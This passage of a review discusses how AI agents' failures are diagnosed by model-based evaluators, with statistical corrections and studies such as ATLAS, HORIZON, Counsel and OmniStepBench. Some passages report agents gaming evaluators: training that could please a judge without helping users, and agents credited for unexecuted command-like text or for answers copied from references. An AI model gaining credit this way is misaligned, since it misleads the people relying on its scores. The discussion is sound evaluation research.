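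The run in which Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions counts as perfect in the success rate, because the agent eventually completed every sub-goal. Success rates also don't measure how many steps an agent takes to give up on an impossible sub-goal. The last column of the table shows that Opus 5 took about ten and Sonnet 5 took about 40.

The evaluator GPT-5.6 Sol produced all these labels, and its progress labels are considerably less reliable than a human reviewer's. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a 50-point gap in clicking, but they could easily explain the few points that separate the Claude models. Wang and colleagues included every action type they observed at least five times, so some drag-and-move percentages may be based on very few actions.

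### ATLAS, a case from production

Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery and other local services, used diagnoses to improve Xiaotuan, an assistant with at least a million daily users. *ATLAS* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the assistant's work into thinking, using tools and writing the response. An evaluator applies narrow checks to each stage, such as whether a rewritten search query keeps the user's intent or whether a recommended shop exists. Other checks cover safety rules and continuity across a conversation. Language models perform 41 of the checks, and ordinary software performs the rest.

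In one example, Xiaotuan recommended food that the user hadn't asked for. A check on the response flagged the irrelevant recommendation, but the response accurately summarised what the search had found. Checks on the earlier stages showed that the agent had misunderstood the request and replaced the food category when it rewrote the query. A developer who saw only the bad recommendation might have tried to improve how the agent writes responses, which would not have helped.

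After repairing individual tools and data, the team trained the agent's model by reinforcement learning, using the evaluator's checks as the reward:

R = G × Σ λₘ sₘ

Here sₘ is the agent's score on check m, and λₘ is the weight of that check. G is 1 if the run passes every safety and compliance check and 0 otherwise, so a run that fails any of them scores 0, however good its recommendation. Each check on the response's relevance or accuracy had a weight of 0.2, and most other rewarded checks had a weight of 0.1.

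An agent trained on an evaluator's scores may learn to please the evaluator without serving users any better, so the team needed independent tests. People compared the new agent with the deployed one on 1,000 requests without knowing which was which. Both used the same underlying model and tools. The share of relevant recommendations rose by 6.2 percentage points, and the share of responses with invented core claims fell by 6.9 points. In a later 14-day experiment with nearly two million users in each group, paid orders rose by 6.13% (95% confidence interval 2.89% to 8.67%). Total transaction value rose by 4.51%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.1355). Meituan now uses the new agent for all of Xiaotuan's traffic.

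This is strong evidence that the training improved the product, but weaker evidence that locating faults was the reason. The experiment had no third group whose agent got the same amount of training with a single overall score as its reward. The reward also left out the two checks that located the fault in the food example, query rewriting and understanding of the request. The agent may have improved at these anyway, since better searches lead to better recommendations, but in that case, rewarding only the final response might have been enough.

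### HORIZON, a case from research

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of failure across tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in controlled steps, either by inserting extra necessary actions or by joining short tasks together. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved, so that they could attribute failures on the longer versions to length.

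GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. An evaluator classified the failures into seven types:

- planning errors;
- misunderstood or unclear instructions;
- changes in the environment that disrupt the agent or escape its notice;
- false assumptions;
- forgotten constraints, such as an early instruction not to modify certain files;
- small errors that accumulate;
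- memory limits, when earlier information no longer fits in the model's input.

Planning errors were the most common type for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. The next most common type was memory limits for GPT-5-mini (18.3%, compared with 2.2% for Claude) and the environment for Claude (32.5%). This suggests giving GPT-5-mini a better way to store information and having Claude check more often whether its actions had the intended effect.

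Breaking failures down by kind of task makes the advice more specific. On websites, planning errors caused more than 72% of each model's failures. The contrast between the models comes mainly from operating-system tasks, where 24.6% of GPT-5-mini's failures involved memory limits and 44.3% of Claude's involved the environment. A web agent developer who relied on the overall figures might therefore work on the wrong problem.

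Wang and colleagues conclude that forgotten constraints, like planning errors, are a dominant bottleneck. Their counts do not support this for Claude, since memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions together make up only 6.6% of its failures. The counts also combine short and long tasks, so they cannot show whether forgetting becomes more common as tasks get longer.

The evaluator's classifications have not been checked much. On 40 failed runs, it agreed well with one human annotator (κ = 0.84), but two human annotators agreed less well with each other (κ = 0.61). The evaluator may have matched one person's way of separating the failure types, which another person would not share. A sample of 40 is also too small to test the rarer types. If the evaluator wrongly assigned "memory limit" to 2% of Claude's other failures, these errors would account for nearly all of the 2.2%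 it reported.

### How wrong diagnoses distort the counts

The effect of such errors on a count depends on two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of runs with a certain failure that the evaluator flags, and *specificity* is the share of runs without it that the evaluator correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of runs with the failure, the apparent share is

q = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity).

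Suppose 5% of runs contain the failure and both rates are 90%. Then

q = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14.

Out of 1,000 runs, the evaluator correctly flags 45 of the 50 that contain the failure and wrongly flags another 95. It therefore reports the failure in 14% of runs, almost three times the true rate of 5%. A developer who opens a flagged run has about a one in three chance of finding the failure.

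*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect evaluator overstates low shares and understates high ones. If the evaluator correctly identifies 90% of cases with a failure and 90% of cases without it, the turning point is 50%. Most failure types are much rarer than that, so their counts will usually be too high.

This matters less if the developer only wants to rank the failure types by frequency and the evaluator is equally accurate on all of them, because the order stays the same. But some failures are harder to recognise. If a second failure occurs in 12% of runs and the evaluator has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity for it, the evaluator reports it in 11.7% of runs. It looks rarer than the first failure although it is more than twice as common, so the developer repairs the less common failure first.

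False alarms also make successful repairs look less effective than they are. If a repair reduces the first failure from 5% of runs to 1%, the apparent share falls only from 14% to 10.8%. The developer sees a drop of less than a quarter, even though the repair removed four-fifths of the failures, and may abandon a change that worked.

### Correcting a count with a hand-checked sample

If the developer knows both rates, solving the equation for p gives the true share:

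p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.05. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To estimate the two rates, a person has to check a sample of runs by hand, including runs the evaluator did not flag, because checking only flagged runs would reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

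The two rates are also estimates, and Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that people often treat them as certain. The correction can also give a negative share. If the evaluator flagged only 8% of runs in the example, the formula would give −2.5%, which would mean that the assumed rates do not fit the data or the sample was unusual.

For rare failures, the correction may not be worth using. Suppose a person checks 200 random runs and finds the failure in ten, and the evaluator is right on nine of those ten and on 171 of the other 190. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected share of failing runs has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, even if the evaluator has judged an unlimited number of runs. Counting the ten failures in the 200 checked runs gives a share of 5%, with a margin of about 3 points. The evaluator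 would need to be right on about 99% of runs without the failure to reduce the corrected share's margin to 2 points.

Another method, PPI++, makes better use of the same sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in a form equivalent to

p = p(hand) + λ · [q(all runs) − q(sample)].

It starts from the hand count and adjusts it if the evaluator flags a larger or smaller share of runs in the whole collection than in the sample. The weight λ depends on how closely the evaluator's judgements follow the person's. In the example, the best weight reduces the margin to about 2.6 points, a modest improvement on counting by hand.

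More runs reduce only the error due to chance. With 1,000 runs, the apparent share in the example is 14%, give or take 2 points. With 100,000 runs it is still 14%, give or take 0.2 points, even though the true share is 5%. Asking the same evaluator about each run several times and taking a majority vote has the same limitation. It removes occasional mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that the evaluator repeats every time.

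The evaluator's error rates can also change when the agent does. Suppose a developer changes an agent and the true share of a failure stays at 5%. If the new agent's runs are harder to judge and specificity drops from 90% to 85%, the apparent share rises from 14% to 18.75%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 10.9%, so the failure appears about twice as common as before, even though its true share hasn't changed.

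Fiedler observed differences of this kind between two models answering biology questions. An evaluator's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is useless. For one evaluator, this value was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with the same error rates made the less accurate model appear better, with high confidence. A developer who has changed an agent therefore needs to check some of its new runs by hand before relying on a corrected count.

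## What happens when diagnoses are given back to the agent

A wrong diagnosis makes a developer's count of failures less accurate, but an agent that receives the same diagnosis may act on it. Zhai and colleagues propose that agents could use *GUIDE*'s diagnoses to correct themselves, but do not test this.

*Corrective context* is a diagnosis in the agent's input that guides its next attempt or action. Developers can provide it in three ways:

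- after a failed run, when the agent tries the task again;
- during a run, as a warning before an action or just after it;
- permanently, as a change to the instructions that the agent reads at the start of every task.

The table shows invented examples of the feedback an agent might receive after overwriting the presentation. In the right-hand column, the evaluator wrongly inferred from the lack of a confirmation message that the save had failed.

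| Use | Right cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | "At step 6 you pressed Ctrl+S, which saved over Presentation.PPT. Choose Save As and enter Presentation V2.PPT." | "At step 6 the save did not finish. Press Ctrl+S again and wait." |
| Warning | "Ctrl+S will overwrite Presentation.PPT. Choose Save As instead." | "Your changes are not saved yet. Press Ctrl+S before you do anything else." |
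| Lasting instruction | "If the task gives a new file name, choose Save As." | "Press Ctrl+S twice at the end of every task, because the first save may fail." |

An agent that follows the wrong advice in the first row will overwrite the file again, but some wrong diagnoses still lead to the right result. Suppose the evaluator had wrongly blamed a mistyped name in the "Save As" window. If it had advised the agent to type the name carefully there, the agent would still have opened the window and created the right file. A successful retry is therefore good evidence that the proposed fix works, but weaker evidence that the stated cause is correct.

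### Agents that diagnose themselves

The best-known early system of this kind is Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. When an agent failed a task, it wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, kept the latest few reflections in memory and tried again. This improved results in programming, question answering and simulated household tasks.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al.) reported that models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers to reasoning problems without any outside information. Some earlier studies had found improvements because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang et al.'s finding is compatible with Reflexion's results, since Reflexion's agents usually received some outside signal that they had failed.

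*MemDoctor* (2026) also found that it matters whether a model is told that an answer is wrong. The study examined 247 wrong answers from agents with a memory, and the researchers knew which stage had caused each error. Without feedback, the model judged a third of these answers correct. When told that an answer was wrong, it at first attributed most errors to the final answering step. The way information had entered memory did not become its most common diagnosis until the fifth round. When information was missing from memory, the model located the fault in 68% of cases but recovered the right answer in only 30%.

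An outside diagnosis can give an agent useful information beyond the fact that it failed. In *CONFIRM* (2026), an agent proposed claims about brain-imaging data, and a separate system rejected 200 of them for lack of support. The agent then revised the rejected claims using either its own critique or the system's diagnosis. On data not used for the revisions, 19% of the claims revised with a diagnosis passed, compared with 5% of those revised with self-critique. The diagnoses helped more, but most of the claims revised with them still failed.

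### A diagnosis compared with a plain retry

An agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without any advice. Researchers therefore have to compare retries with and without the diagnosis to measure what it contributes.

Verma (2026) made this comparison with small programming models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. After a failure, each model had up to eight more attempts. It received either nothing new (a plain retry), its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the program with the test results, or the program and results with an instruction to explain the failure first. The smallest model eventually solved 74.9% of the problems with plain retries and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. The test results appeared to help by 12.2 percentage points when compared with no retry at all, but they lowered the solve rate by 6.1 points compared with plain retries.

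Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The penalty shrank as models became more capable, and for the largest, a seven-billion-parameter model, it was indistinguishable from zero. Today's leading agents use far stronger models, so the penalty may be smaller for them. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, similarly found that for small models, true facts about how a program failed worked better than generic text of the same form, but not better than a plain retry.

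Agents that operate a screen interface can get stuck in the same way. *DiagEval* (2026) describes one that was testing an office application. The dashboard showed six tasks, but the agent counted only four in the "All Tasks" list. When it resumed with its earlier context, it kept recounting the same list. A new attempt used the status filters instead and found one task not started, three in progress and two completed, for a total of six.

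The most careful comparison of right and wrong diagnoses comes from mathematics. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) asked models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every proof. When a proof fails, Lean returns an error message, which serves as the diagnosis. Li and Li used error messages from other problems as wrong diagnoses. The table shows how many of 167 hard problems the model Qwen3.6-27B solved within four attempts. All conditions except the first also included a notice that an earlier attempt had failed.

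| What the model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to write a correct proof | 45 |
| Failure notice | 33 |
| Its failed proof | 18 |
| Its failed proof and the right error message | 40 |
| Its failed proof and a wrong error message | 26 or 27 |
| The right error message without the proof | 41 |
| A wrong error message without the proof | 39 or 47 |

One figure for wrong messages comes from choosing them at random, and the other from choosing them to match the right message in type and length.

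The right message helped considerably when the model could see its failed proof, but mainly by offsetting the harm of seeing it. Most of this benefit came from 50 problems in which the failed proof used an obsolete version of Lean, so the message identified an easily corrected fault. Without the failed proof, right messages did no better than wrong ones. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover, did not benefit from the right message even when it saw its failed proof. It solved 34 of 137 problems with a plain retry and only 12 with its failed proof and the right message.

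Plain retries have an advantage in these experiments because a test suite or proof checker can identify a correct answer as soon as one appears. The model can therefore try many times with little downside. An office agent often has no such check, and each attempt may change files or send messages. If the agent edits a presentation, a developer would have to restore the original before every attempt and would still need a person or program to identify the successful one.

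What the diagnosis contains also matters. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, used 50 small text games in which a model wrote a plan of up to four commands and had up to four attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games when the feedback was only a message that a certain command was not allowed, 18 when it named the location and the rejected command, and 36 when it also listed commands allowed at that point. A Llama model won 8, 9 and 29 games, respectively. Feedback in prose worked about as well as a record with named fields.

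In *GUIDE*'s terms, this suggests that the recommendations may help an agent more than the error analysis. But the game supplied the list of allowed commands, so every suggestion was valid. An evaluator that recommends "Save As" has no guarantee that the command is available. Feedback also can't help an agent correct a failure that the evaluator misses. Ray and Goyal tried 15 programming problems, and every first answer passed the one test that the system could see, so the feedback could not improve any of them, including an answer that later failed a hidden test.

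Some models may hardly use the diagnoses they are given. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) gave AI mathematics tutors either the correct description of a student's misconception or a deliberately wrong one of the same type. The tutors did about equally well with both, even when the prompt put the diagnosis first and told them to address it. The correct diagnosis may therefore have been of little use, though the wrong one did no measurable harm.

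### Warnings during a run

A warning can prevent an error that a retry can't undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person. But the evaluator has to judge an unfinished run, and it may interrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, it assigned the higher risk to the failing one about 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning after it.

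The agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded on 64% of questions that require several facts when it was not interrupted, and on at most 38.5% when it was. GLM-4.7, with the same kind of predictor, lost 0 to 4 points. The clearest benefit came in a simulated household, where warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

The interruptions themselves seem to have caused most of the harm. On the questions, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the trained predictor and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Nearly all the lost runs involved an interruption in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After such an interruption, agents often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search.

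A more detailed warning did not reliably help. When the system replaced its standard warning with an explanation of the suspected problem, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below 57%, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model wrote these explanations, so a separate evaluator might do better. Still, Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would add just 4 to 8 points.

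*Counsel* contains an experiment that varied the quality of the critiques. The researchers used human-rated critiques from the dataset as examples in a simulated online shop, where GPT-5-mini served customers played by GPT-5. They tried two arrangements:

1. The agent received the examples in its standing instructions.
2. An evaluator received them instead. It judged each of the agent's outputs and could ask for one retry, adding its critique to the agent's input.

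The researchers tested both arrangements with no examples, with 20 fully correct critiques, with 20 faulty ones, and with ten of each. Each example paired an agent's output with its critique, such as a complaint that the agent had told a customer the wrong refund amount. A faulty critique either reported a nonexistent error or explained a real one badly. To avoid giving away answers, the researchers never used examples from runs with the same customer as the current task. They ran all 115 tasks ten times per condition, for 1,150 attempts in each.

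The effects were small. The only statistically significant improvement came when the evaluator received 20 fully correct critiques. Giving the same critiques to the agent did not significantly help, and faulty critiques did not significantly harm either. This is mild evidence that critiques are more useful for improving an evaluator than for instructing an agent directly. If the researchers tested each of the six comparisons with the no-example conditions at the usual 5% level, without correcting for multiple comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

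The experiment also does not measure how much a diagnosis of the current run helps the agent. The examples came from other customers' conversations and left out most of the context. In the second arrangement, the agent received critiques of its own outputs, but the evaluator wrote them during the experiment and nobody rated them.

An evaluator can also comment on an action before the agent takes it. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), such comments helped agents propose valid actions in travel planning, where the options are limited. This was harder in a text game with many variants of each command. The presentation task also has limited options, since the program's menu offers only a few ways to save.

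### Weighing gains against losses

Whether corrective context helps depends on how many failures it repairs and how many successes it spoils. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its runs. An evaluator flags 80% of these failures, 65% of its diagnoses are right, and half of the right ones lead to a successful correction. The share of runs gained is

0.30 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.078,

or 7.8 percentage points. Suppose the evaluator also flags 10% of the good runs, and its advice spoils 30% of those. The loss is

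0.70 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.021,

or 2.1 points, so the agent's success rate rises from 70% to 75.7%. If the evaluator flags 40% of good runs instead, the loss is 8.4 points and the agent does slightly worse than without help. The gain disappears at a false-alarm rate of about 37%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but Vasudev and colleagues use the same reasoning in a general form:

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

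Here p is the share of runs that fail without help, r is the share of those failures that the intervention repairs, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In the first example, r is 26% and d is 3%, so the agent has to fail more than about 10% of its runs for the intervention to help. The same evaluator will slightly harm a stronger agent that fails less often than that.

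Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates on about 50 tasks before using an intervention. In their household pilot, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the intervention repaired 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. It helped overall because failures far outnumbered successes. With so few successes, the 56% is only a rough estimate.

The 7.8-point gain also overstates the effect of the diagnosis, because a plain retry would have fixed some of those failures. If a plain retry fixed 20% of the flagged failures, it would gain 4.8 points, and the diagnosis would account for only the remaining 3.0.

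A diagnosis limited to one subtask can reduce the losses from false alarms. If the evaluator wrongly criticises only how the agent saved the presentation, the agent can keep the slide and its title and reconsider a single action. A general warning that the run is failing may lead it to start over. If narrower diagnoses lowered the share of wrongly flagged runs that the agent spoils from 30% to 10%, the loss at a 40% false-alarm rate would fall from 8.4 to 2.8 points, and the intervention would help again. The agent can also check a specific claim against the screen, as a human auditor can.

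This protection is limited because one wrong action can ruin a run if later steps depend on it or the agent can't reverse it. For example, advice to delete the original presentation would concern only the save subtask, but following it could destroy the user's only copy.

### Instructions that last

A retry or a warning affects one run, while a lasting instruction affects every later run in which the agent applies it, so any benefit or harm repeats. Suppose an office agent handles 1,000 tasks a week, 200 of which involve saving a file. A wrong instruction that spoils 10% of those 200 causes 20 failures a week until someone removes it, whereas the same advice given in a single retry could spoil only that run.

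Even a correct lesson can be too broad. The lesson "Always choose Save As" would have kept the presentation from being overwritten, but it would create unwanted copies whenever a user simply asked the agent to save. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) reports this kind of problem in text-adventure games. Agents that had just learned from a failure in a different task avoided repeating some mistakes but scored lower overall than an agent with no memory of past runs.

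BenchTrace contains 1,821 annotated runs from games, simulated environments, shopping and travel planning. In each test, an agent first learned from a run containing a failure. The researchers then placed the agent in another run, just before a similar failure had occurred, and checked whether it avoided the mistake. They separately tested whether the underlying model could detect, locate and explain the original failure. Both models got all three right in fewer than 30% of runs.

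For single-step failures, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases where the model had fully diagnosed the original failure. Where the model had missed the failure or put it in the wrong place, the rate was 39.6%. The paper's figures imply a rate of only about 21% where the model had found the right place but given the wrong explanation. A diagnosis that points to the right step may be worse than none if its explanation is wrong. This evidence is only correlational, and differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. The model's test answers were also separate from what the agent had stored in its memory.

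The benchmark also tests Reflexion on newer tasks. With the model Qwen3-32B, Reflexion avoided known failures more often than an agent without memory on five of six kinds of task, but its overall score was higher on only two. Agents also tended to forget a lesson after nine unrelated runs.

Lessons in an agent's standing instructions don't fade in this way, but they can interfere with one another. Hsu and Lu's *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied a customer-service agent for a telephone company. After each of ten batches of 42 tasks, a model reviewed the failed conversations and recommended changes to the agent's instructions. The study kept the diagnostic procedure the same and compared three ways of making the changes.

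The simplest method edited the instructions as ordinary text. The second stored each rule separately and recorded how it related to others, for example as an exception or as the next step in a procedure. The third, which the researchers developed themselves, also compared each changed rule with related rules and fixed contradictions and repetitions. The researchers measured how many of 66 new tasks the agent solved in all three attempts, and repeated the whole process five times.

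| Method | Before any changes | After 6 batches | After 10 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 9.1% | 21.5% | 19.1% |
| Separate rules without comparison | 9.1% | 45.8% | 24.8% |
| Separate rules with comparison | 9.1% | 53.0% | 66.1% |

All three methods helped at first, so the diagnoses must have contained useful information. Only the third method kept improving. The ordinary text grew from about 23,000 to 83,000 characters, compared with 51,000 for the third method. In one set of runs, a model also found more contradictions in the ordinary text.

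The third method used about six model calls for each update, while the ordinary text used one. Hsu and Lu did not compare them with equal computation, so part of the third method's advantage may come from the extra calls. They also did not insert false instructions, so their results show how a growing collection of lessons can deteriorate, but not how much damage a single wrong diagnosis does.

Comparing rules with one another cannot remove a false instruction that is consistent with the rest, as "Press Ctrl+S twice at the end of every task" might be. Such an instruction can also create misleading evidence. If following it later causes the agent to overwrite another file, an evaluator may attribute the failure to a new cause and add a second instruction to compensate for the first.

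One precaution is to require more evidence for a lasting change than for a retry. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a system that improves the software around a screen-operating agent, runs each task three times from the same starting state. It compares failed runs with the others and links each finding to the decisive step. If one run created Presentation V2.PPT through "Save As" and another overwrote the original with Ctrl+S, the comparison would show the difference and contradict the theory that the save had not finished.

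Developers can also keep a record of where each instruction came from. In Hsu and Lu's system, every proposed edit refers to a finding in the diagnosis. If an auditor later discovers that a finding was wrong, the developer can remove the resulting rule without discarding everything the agent has learned since.

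## How often the diagnoses are wrong

The estimate of how much an agent gains from corrective context assumed that 65% of the diagnoses are right. Whether this is realistic depends on the evaluator, the task and which parts of a diagnosis have to be right. An evaluator may notice that a run failed but blame the wrong step, or blame the right step for the wrong reason.

### Kinds of error

The overwritten presentation can illustrate the main kinds. To add a late symptom, suppose the agent also opened an email program after pressing Ctrl+S at step 6, and at step 8 could not find Presentation V2.PPT to attach.

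| Kind of error | What the evaluator might report |
|---|---|
| False alarm | "Step 2: the agent clicked the wrong slide." (It clicked the last slide, which is correct.) |
| Missed error | "Step 6: success. The agent saved the file." |
| Right place, wrong reason | "Step 6: fail. The save did not finish." |
| Symptom taken for cause | "Step 8: fail. The agent could not find the attachment." |

A developer can expose the false alarm by opening step 2, but has no hint of where to look for a missed error. A quick check won't catch the wrong reason, because step 6 really is faulty. A diagnosis that reports a symptom is even harder to catch, because everything in it is true. An evaluator can also make any of these errors because it lacks information that isn't in the run, such as a company's rules for where to save files.

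### False alarms and wrong reasons

*Counsel* measures this most directly, because people rated the written critiques as well as the verdicts. The agents in the dataset served customers of a simulated online shop or analysed data by writing code. Three evaluator configurations judged every step: GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort, the same model with low effort, and Qwen3-235B, which does no separate reasoning. At least one of them reported an error in 225 runs, and three data scientists rated the resulting 1,131 critiques. All three rated 15 of the runs to measure their agreement, which was good (Krippendorff's α = 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The other runs had one rater each.

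| Evaluator | Critiques | Fully correct | Right place, wrong or inadequate reason | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) |
| All | 1,131 | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) |

Across all their critiques, the evaluators found the right place in 75% and were fully correct in 49%. The paper's abstract gives higher figures for "the strongest judge", about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning, but no evaluator reached both across all the tasks. The closest match is Qwen3-235B judging customer-service runs by an agent built on the same model, where 77 of 87 critiques had the right place (88.5%) and 56 were fully correct (64.4%). The abstract therefore describes a best case, but the pooled rates include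 a low-effort configuration that a careful developer would avoid. The other two were fully correct about 60% of the time.

Even when an evaluator identified a real error, its explanation was wrong or inadequate in about a third of cases (289 of 844). The explanation was adequate in the other two thirds, which is close to the 65% assumed for corrective context. Some of the inadequate explanations may only have been vague, though, and a vague explanation probably harms an agent less than a false one.

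More reasoning helped considerably, with GPT-OSS-120B at high effort raising 68 false alarms instead of 187 and locating 362 real errors instead of 266. The kind of task also affected accuracy, but differently for each model. Qwen3-235B's critiques were fully correct 63% of the time for customer service and 43% for data analysis, while GPT-OSS-120B with high effort was about equally good at both. A developer who tests an evaluator on one kind of task therefore can't assume it will be as accurate on another.

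In one false alarm from the dataset, an evaluator criticised a data-analysis agent for a reasonable intermediate step before the agent had finished the work. The study's design encouraged such mistakes because the evaluators received only the run up to each step, whereas the human raters saw all of it. The prompt also told the evaluators to report any error, including unnecessary steps. An evaluator that works after the run has ended, as *GUIDE* does, can see how a step turned out and should raise fewer such alarms.

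The 25% is a share of the reported errors, not of the correct steps, so readers cannot use it to calculate the evaluators' specificity or predict how many good runs they would wrongly fail.

### Errors that the evaluator misses

*Counsel* did not measure how many errors the evaluators missed, but its counts give a minimum for Qwen3-235B. In the same runs, GPT-OSS-120B with high effort located 362 real errors and Qwen3-235B located 216, so Qwen3-235B must have missed at least 146, or 40%, of the real errors. It had the lowest share of false alarms of the three evaluators, but it also reported far fewer errors.

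Some missed errors are surprisingly crude. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, tested 42 models as agents on 233 tasks, and a model-based evaluator gave all or part of the score for 4,096 runs. Software then searched these for suspicious cases, such as a run that earned points without producing the required file. It flagged 182, and a second model from a different family checked each of them against the run. In 143 cases, it concluded that nothing in the run justified the points:

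- In 86 runs, the agent had repeated itself until it ran out of room in its input, without finishing the task.
- In 26, the evaluator had mistaken the reference answer in its scoring instructions for the agent's answer.
- In 20, the agent had written text that looked like a command but never executed one.
- In seven, the agent's output was incomplete or malformed.
- In four, the agent had run out of time.

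One agent had to look at a picture of a book, find out which disease its author had died of, and write the answer to a file. It had the right answer but only wrote text resembling a command to save it, so no file existed. The evaluator still gave it full credit. Another agent had to find implausible values in a table of places and replied that there were none. The table had two, and the evaluator credited the agent with finding both, naming the places and values it had taken from the reference answer. This explanation is detailed and describes the table accurately, but anyone who reads the agent's one-line reply can see that the agent found neither value.

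The 143 cases are 3.5% of the runs the evaluator scored, but the true rate of undeserved credit could be higher because the software looked only for known warning signs. Most (124) came from the 12 models that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware with a limited input length, and those agents got stuck more often. All the cases of endless repetition and imitation commands came from this group. Developers who use stronger agents should see fewer of these two failures, but the evaluator also confused the reference answer with the agent's when it scored the other models.

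Checks like these are easy to run because ordinary software can test whether a file exists or a command ran. In a sample of 100 runs, the evaluator's scores differed from experts' scores by an average of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the corrections, and by 0.049 after them. However, the procedure can only lower scores, so it would not help an agent that the evaluator had wrongly failed.

### Whether a sub-goal was completed, and why not

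The evaluator for OSWorld-Pro answers several questions about each step, so its accuracy can be compared across questions. The table shows the best evaluator, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning effort, next to a human reviewer who labelled the same steps independently. Wang and colleagues measured both with macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of an evaluator's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

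| Question about the step | Best evaluator | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal does it serve? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does it complete the sub-goal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the sub-goal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The evaluator scores close to the reviewer on the first two questions and 19 and 30 points lower on the other two. Its completion score is somewhat inflated because it covers only steps on which the evaluator had already answered the other three questions correctly. But the evaluator also identifies the final status of whole sub-goals with 94.1% accuracy, a figure without that restriction, so it is good at recognising completion.

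Feasibility matters for a diagnosis because it determines whether the agent or the software is to blame. The evaluator called the sub-goal infeasible in 5.1% of steps, while the human annotators did so in 15.3%, so it recognised at most a third of the infeasible cases. An evaluator that called every sub-goal feasible would score about 46, so this evaluator's 61.9 is only a modest improvement.

Additional reasoning made this worse. With no reasoning, the same model called 9.7% of steps infeasible and scored 67.5. Wang and colleagues point out that feasibility can be hard to judge, since a menu option that seems missing may be in an unopened submenu. This explains some of the evaluator's trouble, though the human reviewers faced the same menus.

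Suppose an agent spends 20 steps searching for an export option that the program doesn't have. The evaluator correctly reports that the agent did not complete the sub-goal, but wrongly treats the sub-goal as feasible. A developer would conclude that the agent is bad at navigating menus and might train it to search more persistently, when the agent should have given up sooner and told the user.

An evaluator can therefore judge whether a sub-goal was completed nearly as well as a person can, yet be poor at identifying why it was not. OSWorld-Pro tests labels rather than written explanations, so its scores don't transfer directly to *GUIDE*. They do suggest that the causes *GUIDE* reports may be considerably less accurate than its verdicts.

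### Finding the decisive error

A failed run often contains many errors, and a developer usually wants to know which one made the difference. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this question a precise form. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistake at step t with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow correctly from the change. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is *decisive* if

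Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Annotators apply the definition by judgement, since they don't actually rerun the task.

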